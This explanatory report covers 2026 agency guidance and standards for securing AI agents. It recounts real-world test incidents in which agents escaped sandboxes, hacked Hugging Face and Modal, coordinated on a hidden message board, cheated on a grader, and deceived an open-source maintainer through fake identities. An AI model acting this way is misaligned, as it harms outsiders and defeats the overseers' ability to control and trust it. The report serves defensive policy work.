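The NCSC treats the safeguards that developers train into models as a baseline but advises organisations not to rely on them alone, because attackers may get round them and they may be too weak for higher-risk work. Where a failure would do more harm than the organisation can tolerate, the NCSC suggests adding checks. Turner mentions classifiers, which are models trained to flag suspicious inputs or outputs, and "deterministic provers", which use fixed logical rules to check whether an action meets set conditions.

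A classifier is itself a trained model, so a well-worded attack may fool it too. A deterministic check gives the same answer however persuasive the attacker's message is, but someone has to write down the condition precisely. For example, the condition could be "no payment to an account the vendor has not confirmed", but "no suspicious payments" would be too vague to check.

The NCSC takes the same view of written instructions. It advises organisations to tell an agent what to achieve, which actions it may take and when to stop and ask, and to identify "red lines" it must not cross. The agency notes that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits" and may take a goal literally.

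Instructions can also get lost during long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a task exceeds that limit, the harness may replace earlier text with a summary that leaves out an instruction. Suppose the building firm's manager writes in the morning that the assistant must not promise deliveries before Thursday. By the afternoon, the summary might include forty supplier messages but omit the rule. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, and tells organisations to combine them with technical and operational controls.

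ASD is blunter about the model's weakness than the joint guidance was in May. In September it published guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk in agent systems. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* gives ASD's view in its headline and reports that ASD urges organisations to put controls in the harness. The NCSC's David C. shares ASD's view of prompt injection.

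Ordinary code in the harness can block a tool call however the model interprets a message, but not everything in a harness is a reliable control. In an earlier update, ASD defined a harness as the layer that handles planning, tool use, verification of outputs and coordination between agents. Some of that work may depend on a model that an attacker can deceive. The harness also makes a model more capable, since good planning and many tools let an agent do more than the model could alone. Improving the harness may therefore increase the harm a hijacked agent can do, unless the organisation also tightens the limits on the agent.

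### Sandboxes, network access and the off switch

The NCSC gives the most detail on containment. Its August advice says agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that controls which files, programs and network services they can reach. For especially risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

When an agent does need a connection, the NCSC recommends that the operator deny network access by default and permit only the necessary connections, using an "allowlist". An agent that checks exchange rates, for example, might be able to reach one bank's website and nothing else. The usual approach of blocking known bad sites fails as soon as an attacker sets up a new one.

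An allowlist would do little for the building firm, because its assistant has to reach the mail server anyway. Where an allowlist gives too little control, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the outside world and can interpret requests to the service in use. The proxy could let replies to known suppliers through and hold a message to a new address until the manager approves it.

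The NCSC sets out four levels of maturity for network restrictions. At the lowest, the agent has unrestricted access. At the highest, it has no external access and uses a locally hosted model, because calling a developer's cloud service would count as external access. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. The top network level is not the right target for every agent, since an email assistant needs a network to work. The network scale is more useful for showing how much protection an organisation gives up with each connection it allows.

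Credentials need limits too. The NCSC counts every key, login session and access grant available to an agent as part of the agent's "blast radius", the range of things a failure could damage. Like the joint guidance, the August advice recommends short-lived credentials and a separate identity for each agent. It also describes a way to keep secrets from the agent entirely. The agent sends a request without a key, and a proxy adds the key on the way out. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't make it reveal the key, but could still make it send harmful requests through the proxy, so the key's permissions must be narrow as well.

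The NCSC warns that an agent might escape its sandbox by exploiting a misconfiguration or a software flaw, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. It also advises separating the agent from the supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model. In the AISI incident, the agent didn't need to escape to reach the internet, because the testers had deliberately given it access.

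An organisation should also be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that this may take more than ending the agent's own process, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agent and the model. Cutting off the model leaves the harness with nothing to choose the next step, while restricting network access limits the harm that a program the agent has already started can do elsewhere. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the problem, so the NCSC wants organisations to monitor agents live, protect their logs and cover agent activity in their ordinary incident response.

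### What people must approve

The joint guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions, as Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* also notes. The NCSC's August advice gives more options. A person can approve actions before they happen (human *in* the loop) or watch and be able to intervene (human *on* the loop), or the agent can run without review (human *out of* the loop). The right arrangement depends on what an unexpected action could do. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technically enforced controls, real-time monitoring and a named person or group responsible for the agent.

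"Oversight" is a looser requirement than "approval", because a person who watches a screen and can step in is enough to meet it. But the NCSC warned in its own May summary that agents may act faster than people can meaningfully review. If a procurement agent pays a fraudulent invoice in two seconds, the person watching sees the payment only after it has gone through. The joint guidance's approval rule is therefore better for irreversible actions. Oversight suits work made up of many small steps that are easy to undo, such as sorting mail.

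The agencies also differ in how much responsibility they give people. In its May summary, the NCSC says that humans remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. It advises organisations to decide who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it before connecting it to real data. The NCSC adds that these people should have the power and the incentive to intervene. Incentive matters because an employee whose bonus depends on the number of invoices the agent processes, for example, has a reason not to stop it.

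ICAEW is the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Its *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* concludes from AISI's incident report that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents become more capable, and recommends training staff on AI scenarios they might meet in their own jobs. A human reviewer did stop the malicious code in AISI's case, but one success is weak support for putting vigilance first, and the reviewer worked on the open-source project, not for the organisation that ran the agent. The NCSC's combination of people and enforced limits is safer, because a blocked connection stays blocked even when a reviewer is tired.

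ASD's published advice is less specific about approval. In guidance for security leaders, ASD (2026) calls human oversight essential and warns that excessive access, untrusted inputs and automated actions without adequate safeguards can open new routes for attackers.

### Whom the advice addresses

The intended readers differ, sometimes even between documents from the same agency. The NCSC aimed its May summary at anyone involved in designing, developing, deploying or operating agents. Its August advice is primarily for organisations that build environments where agents will have significant autonomy. ASD wrote its guidance on AI in cyber defence for chief information security officers and other senior security staff, and assumed they already understood the basic concepts.

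The building firm has no security chief or sandbox. It probably rents its assistant from a software company, which decides where the assistant runs and what it can access. The May summary is short enough for the manager to use directly. The August advice would be more useful to the firm as a list of questions for the software company: which outside services the assistant can contact, whether the firm can see a full record of its actions, and how quickly someone can shut it down.

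Some advice concerns people who never chose to use an agent. The NCSC encourages operators to make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that others can look up and adding identifying details to outgoing messages. If an agent floods a small shop's website with requests, the shop can then find out whom to contact. ASD has also advised organisations whose systems agents might reach. It issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, and GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports advice that organisations developing software, particularly websites and online services, should scan it for vulnerabilities and properly authenticate its users. These precautions help against both criminals' agents and respectable companies' agents that have gone wrong.

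The British position may change again. The NCSC says it is working with partners on formal guidance to replace the August advice, but it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

| Five Eyes advice | Autonomy | Safeguards in the model | Human role | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only, though with talk of phased expansion; Canada's edition keeps the limit | Input controls only partly reduce common risks | Approve high-impact actions | Developers, vendors and operators in government, critical infrastructure and industry |
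| CISA's summaries of the joint guidance | Begin with low-risk uses; no broad access | Use layered defences | "Robust oversight" | Developers, vendors and operators |
| NCSC summary, May 2026 | Low-risk tasks only; bounded pilots first | Agents inherit LLM weaknesses such as prompt injection | Named people own, monitor and can stop the agent | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents |
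| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | As much as the task needs and the organisation's risk tolerance allows | A baseline; never the only protection | In, on or out of the loop, depending on the consequences; oversight for higher-risk uses | Organisations building environments for highly autonomous agents |
| ASD's own advice, 2026 | Start with lower-risk uses, then expand | Prompt injection cannot be fixed; put controls in the harness | Human oversight is essential | Varies; security leaders for the advice on cyber defence |

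## When agents exceed their instructions

In the incidents that led to the NCSC's August advice, agents under test went beyond their tasks and acted against real people and companies, although nobody had told them to and no outside attacker was involved. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, called such events "control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. CAISSI wrote NIST's share of the document.

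### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

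A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies include near-misses because they can expose weak controls before an agent does damage.

The NSA's own press release (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with "real-world impacts" that fall outside "the user's intent". By that description, an agent that broke out of its limits but affected nothing outside the laboratory might not count, while an agent that a criminal had hijacked would. Under the joint document, the first would count and the second would not, so an organisation that keeps a register of control incidents should follow that document.

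A control incident, which can be over in minutes and cause no damage, is also much less serious than a "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), uses that term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

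### Source and target

US federal law already defines a cybersecurity incident as, roughly, an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or a security policy. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or a body of information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

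The same event can be a control incident for an agent's developer and a cybersecurity incident for another company, for example if the agent breaks into that company's servers on its own. But a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery without authority, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments.

The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes an imminent threat to a system, whereas an imminent risk of a control incident counts only as a near-miss. A company might therefore have to log the same close call as an incident in one register and as a near-miss in the other.

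### Hard cases

Suppose malicious instructions in an email make the building firm's assistant forward the firm's bank details to a stranger. The agencies would not count this as a control incident, because they treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. They say the same of a model with a deliberate backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Their exact wording is that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so it could still be a control incident if a hijacked agent goes on to do things its attacker never asked for.

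A technician misconfigures the assistant's permissions and gives it access to the payroll folder. The assistant's instructions confine it to the mailbox, but it opens the folder anyway to look for a supplier's address. This is a control incident if the action is significant, because the agencies include agents that exploit a weakness "introduced by human error". Without that rule, a firm could blame the technician for every such event and never ask why the agent went beyond its instructions.

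Suppose the manager gives an ambiguous instruction, such as "Get the timber here by Friday, whatever it takes." The assistant then falsely tells the merchant that a rival has offered faster delivery. The manager had neither told it to lie nor forbidden it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant.

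The word "implicit" means the definition covers this case if honest dealing is an unwritten policy of the firm. But the firm will usually decide after the event what its unwritten policies were. It can say the instruction allowed the lie to keep its record clean, or blame the agent to excuse a careless instruction. The meaning of "significant" can be disputed in the same way, and the agencies list severity scores as work they still have to do.

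When an agent is stopped before it does harm, the classification depends on whether it had already got past a limit. If the assistant tries to open the payroll folder and the file server blocks it, the limit has held and the firm has had a near-miss at most. If the assistant gets into the folder and the technician shuts it down before it copies anything, the limit has failed and the firm has had a control incident without harm.

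### One category in May, two in October

The joint guidance of May 2026 groups hijacking and misaligned conduct under "behaviour risks". The October definition separates them by who directed the action. Of the May guidance's examples, the agent that disabled security updates to maximise uptime would probably be the subject of a control incident under this definition, but the patching agent that deleted firewall logs would not, because a malicious insider had asked it to.

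Someone designing an agent's permissions can reasonably treat hijackings and control incidents together, since narrow access limits the harm from both. An investigator has to separate them. After a hijacking, the investigator looks for the attacker and the poisoned material, but a control incident has no attacker, so the investigator has to examine how the developer trained the model and what its task rewarded.

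The operator may not know at first which kind of event has occurred, because a log entry showing that the assistant forwarded an email with bank details looks the same in both cases. It therefore makes sense to cut off the agent's access immediately and classify the event later.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cyber evaluation that went wrong between 25 and 28 July. Staff were comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models 122 times in all. They had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

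Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so these figures don't reliably show how often such conduct occurs.

This was the agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left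 behind.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which AISI considered good luck.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding some.

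This episode is a real example of an ambiguous instruction. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The prompt cannot fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

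AISI is also unsure whether, or when, the agent distinguished real targets from a fictional exercise. This makes it much harder to predict how the same model would behave in an office, but it doesn't affect the classification, because the October definition depends on what an agent did and who directed it.

The same incident can be attributed to different sources depending on which organization records it. For example, the agent planted instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. If another company's coding assistant had followed them, AISI would have recorded a control incident, while that company would have recorded an ordinary case of prompt injection.

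### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The more damaging case began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The model most responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and to communicate, leaving one another messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's infrastructure.

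The agents were looking for answers to the test. On July 9, one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data and a range of credentials. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Other agents meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrative control of a research cluster.

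Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack from start to finish. The company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
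- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know that the board existed. By 8 July, agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

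The alert that exposed the operation came on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day, notified the company and went public on 21 July. The failure was one of communication as well as detection. People at OpenAI had seen the important signs weeks before the break-in, but the information had not reached those who could have acted on it.

OpenAI attributes the agents' persistence to the difficulty of the tasks and a mistaken belief about the grader. Among the 898 ExploitGym tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read, in public material about the test, that the grader also checked how a solver had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack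 on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Some of the agents raised the question of authorisation in their written reasoning. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

That exchange is hard to classify under the October definition. If the third agent counts as an "adversarial source", then the agent that obeyed it was acting on instructions, and the definition doesn't cover its conduct. The definition is better read as treating the agents as a group, because the agencies refer to "one or more" agents and nobody outside the group had directed any of them to attack Hugging Face. Otherwise, a developer could exclude a control incident from the definition by pointing out that its agents had given each other orders.

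OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The company responded by quarantining the research model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) and delaying its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It also promised more isolated sandboxes and more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that models from other companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, also escaped test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at these companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Those numbers are guesses, but nobody can rule them out when monitoring is as patchy as OpenAI's and AISI's was.

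### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their practices in five stages, which follow NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. The events of the summer include an example for each stage.

| Stage | Practices | An example from summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. | AISI gave agents open internet access by default and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved |
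| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | OpenAI's tool raised an alert in June, and the evaluation continued |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate undesired activity and shut it down. | AISI ended all runs within an hour, then reviewed the records of all 122 |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. | OpenAI resumed evaluations after a rebuild, and its agents got out again |
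| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the targeted project, before it published its report |

Much of the first practice repeats ordinary security advice, such as least privilege and strict allowlists for network access. Other parts address agents that work together or try to keep operating after their task ends. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after each run so that one agent's notes cannot reach the next. They want developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and to pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. They also recommend telling agents the scope and limits of their task, which would have removed some of the ambiguity in AISI's test.

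The agencies recommend that developers assume, when building their controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". On that assumption, a misconfigured server is a risk even if no attacker finds it, because the developer's own agent is likely to find and exploit it.

Under the second practice, organisations should set criteria for what counts as an incident or near-miss, run drills and work with independent outside auditors. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to know the risks beforehand. OpenAI's experience in early July supports this, although an executive who didn't know about the message board would probably also have approved the restart.

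The guidance advises developers to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. It adds an unusual precaution, which is to use AI systems only where an attacker that went out of scope could not harm critical systems. Johnson takes this as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain AI. The passage concerns the narrower danger that an AI system may go out of scope while testing the controls.

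Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that developers depend almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to review. This makes the fourth practice, on validating the monitors, one of the most important of the ten, since a developer that never checks its monitor may mistake a lack of alerts for good behaviour.

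The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the practices particularly concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, but the NSA's press release urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. That is too much to ask of the building firm, which has no model weights to guard and no training runs to stop. It could still distinguish incidents from near-misses and keep a list of both.

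### The people on the receiving end

Hugging Face was not training or testing OpenAI's agents, and the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no such role either. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave such victims dangerously exposed.

Seven of the ten practices concern what the operator does with its own agents, staff and infrastructure. They help outsiders if they work, but they don't give outsiders anything to do or insist on.

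The last three practices do involve outside parties. They call for the operator to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). Under practice 2, the agencies also recommend a channel through which affected third parties can report an incident to the operator. AISI's response is an example of coordination. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, and it also contacted other affected parties.

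All of this depends on the operator knowing that something has happened. OpenAI did not receive the alert that uncovered the operation until three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, so it could not have told Hugging Face anything useful before then. An inbound channel would not have helped either, because Hugging Face did not know which company to call. Making agents traceable, as the NCSC advised in August, would fill that gap better than any of the reporting practices, at least for agents that stay within the systems where their operator has labelled their traffic.

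A victim also cannot enforce the practices. An operator that discovers a break-in by its own agent and tells no one has ignored advice, but whether it has also broken the law depends on other rules. The United States has been preparing mandatory reporting under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Key details were still uncertain as of late September, according to Poireault (2026) in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The act places the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an attack, and was not written for a developer whose agent attacks somebody else.

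NIST plans to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility and coordinate when an AI incident involves all of them. In May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and it published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names several areas for future work, including an update to the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and better sharing of information about incidents.

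## How advice becomes a standard and then a requirement

NIST's incident practices and the May 2026 guidance are both advice that an operator can ignore. Advice becomes a requirement that an organisation can prove it has met once standards bodies make it precise and a law, contract or supervisor makes it binding. Some advice becomes binding while it is still vague, and some precise standards remain optional.

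### What a standard needs

Fire doors show the difference between advice and a standard. A builder advised to "fit doors that hold back a fire" has to decide what is good enough. A 30-minute fire door is a design that has survived half an hour in a test furnace whose temperature follows a prescribed curve. Two laboratories testing the same design should get the same result, and a building inspector can rely on the certificate without seeing the test.

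A certificate first requires a clear definition of what is being certified. A laboratory certifying a door tests it together with its frame, hinges and seals, because a good door on bad hinges can fall out. For an AI agent, the definition would have to include the model, the harness, the tools and the permissions. These would also have to stay the same long enough for the certificate to be useful, but a software company may replace the model behind an assistant overnight without changing the product's name.

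Assessors can avoid that problem by examining the company instead, although a company with excellent procedures can still sell an agent that is easy to hijack. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a European review of the subject, lists management systems, organisations and people among the things that can be assessed, alongside products, services and processes.

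A standard also needs requirements that an assessor can check and a method that leads different assessors to the same answer. Drafters mark requirements with "shall" and use "should" for recommendations, which an organisation can decline to follow and still conform to the standard. Guidance can omit all of this because its readers use their own judgement, so one document can serve both a hospital and a bank. The six agencies state in a disclaimer that their material is "of a general nature".

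### Rewriting "use short-lived credentials"

In the appendix to the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete". An engineer will understand the idea, but an assessor would want to know which credentials it covers, how soon they must expire, and what happens if a job runs for three weeks. A committee might write:

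> Every key, token or certificate that gives an agent access to another system shall stop working within 60 minutes of being issued or within one minute of the job ending, whichever comes first. The agent shall not hold any other secret that it can use to obtain a new credential.

The times are illustrative, and a real committee would debate them. The second sentence closes a loophole. Many login systems issue a short-lived access token with a "refresh token", which may last for months and lets the holder obtain new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can keep obtaining them after the first one expires. Under this requirement, a service outside the agent's control would issue each new credential after checking that the job was still running.

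The pass condition could have three parts:

1. The assessor obtains the issuing service's log for the past 30 days and calculates the lifetime of every credential it gave to an agent. A single lifetime over 60 minutes is a fail.
2. The assessor copies a working credential, waits for it to expire and tries to use it. The receiving system has to refuse.
3. The assessor cancels a job, waits one minute and tries that job's credential. Again, the system has to refuse.

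The last test would catch a common design in which a server checks a token's signature and expiry time but doesn't check with the issuer that the token is still valid. Such a token keeps working for the rest of its hour after someone cancels the job.

Two assessors with the same logs and systems should reach the same result, although neither would find an unregistered agent. The requirement limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but a pass would not show a buyer that an agent is protected against hijacking. A hijacked email assistant can forward a firm's bank details in seconds, using a credential issued only a minute earlier. The committee would need other requirements to address hijacking.

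### Trying the same with "monitor for goal drift"

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. The agencies tell operators to look for it by "comparing active objectives against approved baseline specifications before execution". Rewritten as a requirement, this becomes: "The operator shall compare the agent's current objective with its approved objective before each action, and shall block the action if they differ." No assessor could apply this sentence, although it is worded as a requirement.

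The main trouble is that an LLM agent does not store its current objective in any single place. An assessor could check against the manager's original request, but that request stays the same while the agent drifts, so the check would always pass. The model's written plan changes at almost every step, even when the agent is working properly. The plan may also be a poor guide to what the agent will do next, since the agencies warn that agents can misrepresent their actions.

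The approved objective is too loose to serve as a baseline. Suppose a merchant asks the building firm's assistant about a delivery date, and in answering, the assistant looks up the merchant's phone number, then last year's order, then the contract, then the merchant's credit record. Two sensible assessors could disagree about whether and when it drifted. The standard would need a rule for how large a difference from the baseline counts as drift.

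The standard could supply recorded runs in which experts have marked the drift, and set maximum error rates that any monitor must meet on them. This would be better than having an operator ask a second model to score each step, because the score would depend on which model the operator chose and how they worded the question.

A standard for drift monitors would have to limit false alarms as well as misses. Suppose one action in 10,000 is real drift, and a monitor catches 90% of drift but wrongly flags 1% of normal actions. Over 10,000 actions, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. A standard that set only a minimum detection rate might pass this monitor, and the staff reading its alerts would soon learn to ignore them. Experts would first have to agree on the marked runs, and the agencies list creating realistic benchmark data among the work still to do.

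A committee could still write requirements for the procedures around the judgement. It could require the operator to record the approved objective, log every plan and tool call, and name a person to review alerts. An assessor can check all of these, but an operator could pass with a monitor that had never detected anything.

### From a British code to a European standard

One set of AI security guidance has nearly become a standard. The UK's NCSC and America's CISA published guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built on them in a draft code and asked for comments in the summer of 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The government then added a principle on disposing of data and models safely, and defined a role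 for "data custodians", who control access to the data an AI system uses.

The finished Code, published on 31 January 2025, has 13 principles. DSIT borrowed "shall" and "should" from standards bodies but defined "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A company can therefore ignore a "shall" provision without breaking any rule, but it can't then honestly claim to follow the Code.

In April 2025, ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" under the original 13. The move gave the text an international owner, but ETSI also introduced a flaw by listing 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the specification. These included a 2022 draft from NIST, the final version that replaced it, and a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework. Under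 a strict reading, a small software company would have had to work through all 21.

The specification then became a European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies considered the draft between September and December 2025, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

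ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of the European standard, corrects the flaw by making every outside reference optional. It also notes that the Code's "developer" can be a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, and that its "system operator" can be a "deployer". The provisions hardly changed between the British Code and the European standard. The standard even keeps an apparent slip from the Code, defining "affected entities" as people and technologies that are *not* directly affected by AI systems.

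In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, DSIT's Hall describes the European standard as turning secure-by-design principles into "clear, testable requirements". This is true of some provisions. For instance, an assessor can check whether a company has published a vulnerability disclosure policy. But a requirement for a "thorough assessment" of risks leaves the assessor to decide what is thorough. ETSI refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformance. The standard was published before that specification was finished, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that it was still in development.

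### How far the European standard covers agents

At its security conference in October 2026, ETSI (2026) presented EN 304 223 as a baseline for agentic AI. The standard never mentions agents, but it applies to them because it covers AI systems in general, and several of its provisions suit them well.

| Subject | What EN 304 223 contains | What it leaves open for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | "Shall": grant only what the system needs to function, and assess the risk | Whether to check permissions again at each tool call |
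| Credentials | "Shall": review access controls and choose suitable measures | How long a credential may last; whether each agent needs its own identity |
| Hostile inputs | "Shall": design systems to withstand attacks | How often an attack may succeed |
| Human oversight | "Should": build in the means for it. "Shall": maintain technical measures where oversight is a risk control | Which actions need a person's approval |
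| Logs | "Shall": record system and user actions. "Should": analyse the records | How to keep an agent from altering its own log |
| Changes in behaviour | "Should": monitor performance over time | What counts as drift |
| Recovery | "Shall": have a tested recovery plan. "Should": be able to restore a known good state | What to do about payments or messages already sent |

ETSI's treatment of logs fits the two worked examples. ETSI requires logging because an assessor can see whether a log exists. It only recommends spotting dangerous changes in behaviour, which takes judgement.

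ETSI's provision on hostile inputs is harder to interpret. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which ETSI defines broadly enough to include prompt injection. If "withstand" means that no attack succeeds, every LLM agent that reads outside material probably fails, because the NCSC and ASD both believe engineers cannot fully prevent prompt injection. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will carry higher risk even after an organisation applies controls. A more reasonable reading is that a system must keep successful attacks rare and limit the harm they do, but the standard doesn't give assessors a figure for either.

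The next document in the series, which ETSI (2026) announced in January, will not fill these gaps. It is a technical report that applies the 13 principles to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

### How voluntary documents gain force

A large buyer, such as a health service, could make EN 304 223 compulsory for its suppliers by buying only from companies that conform to it. Hall expects organisations to cite the standard in procurement and supplier requirements. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a British government plan that uses standards, procurement and product regulation to improve cybersecurity, although DSIT's codes of practice remain voluntary.

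Private contracts work in much the same way. An organisation that follows EN 304 223 has to investigate any outside provider it works with, and should make sure that the provider follows the standard too, which helps the standard spread. The building firm could ask its software company for a contract term based on the credential requirement above. If the company issued credentials that lasted a year, the firm could point to a breach. A promise to "monitor for goal drift" would be much harder to enforce, because the company could call almost any log review monitoring.

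Advice can affect a firm's liability after something has gone wrong. If the firm's assistant leaked a customer's bank details and the customer sued for negligence, the court would ask whether the firm had taken reasonable care. The customer's lawyer could cite the May guidance as evidence of what security experts recommend. The agencies disclaim liability for losses that result from relying on their advice, but a court could still consider the guidance. Vague recommendations make the firm's defence harder, because the customer can easily allege that the firm monitored too little, and the firm has no defined threshold to show that it met. Conforming to a standard would help the firm's defence, though a court could still find that the standard was too lax.

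### The American bank examiners' framework

Supervisors can influence organisations without a precise standard or a new law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote a framework for bank examiners in autumn 2026. The framework deals mainly with generative AI and agents, because the OCC's recent principles on managing model risk cover other kinds of AI.

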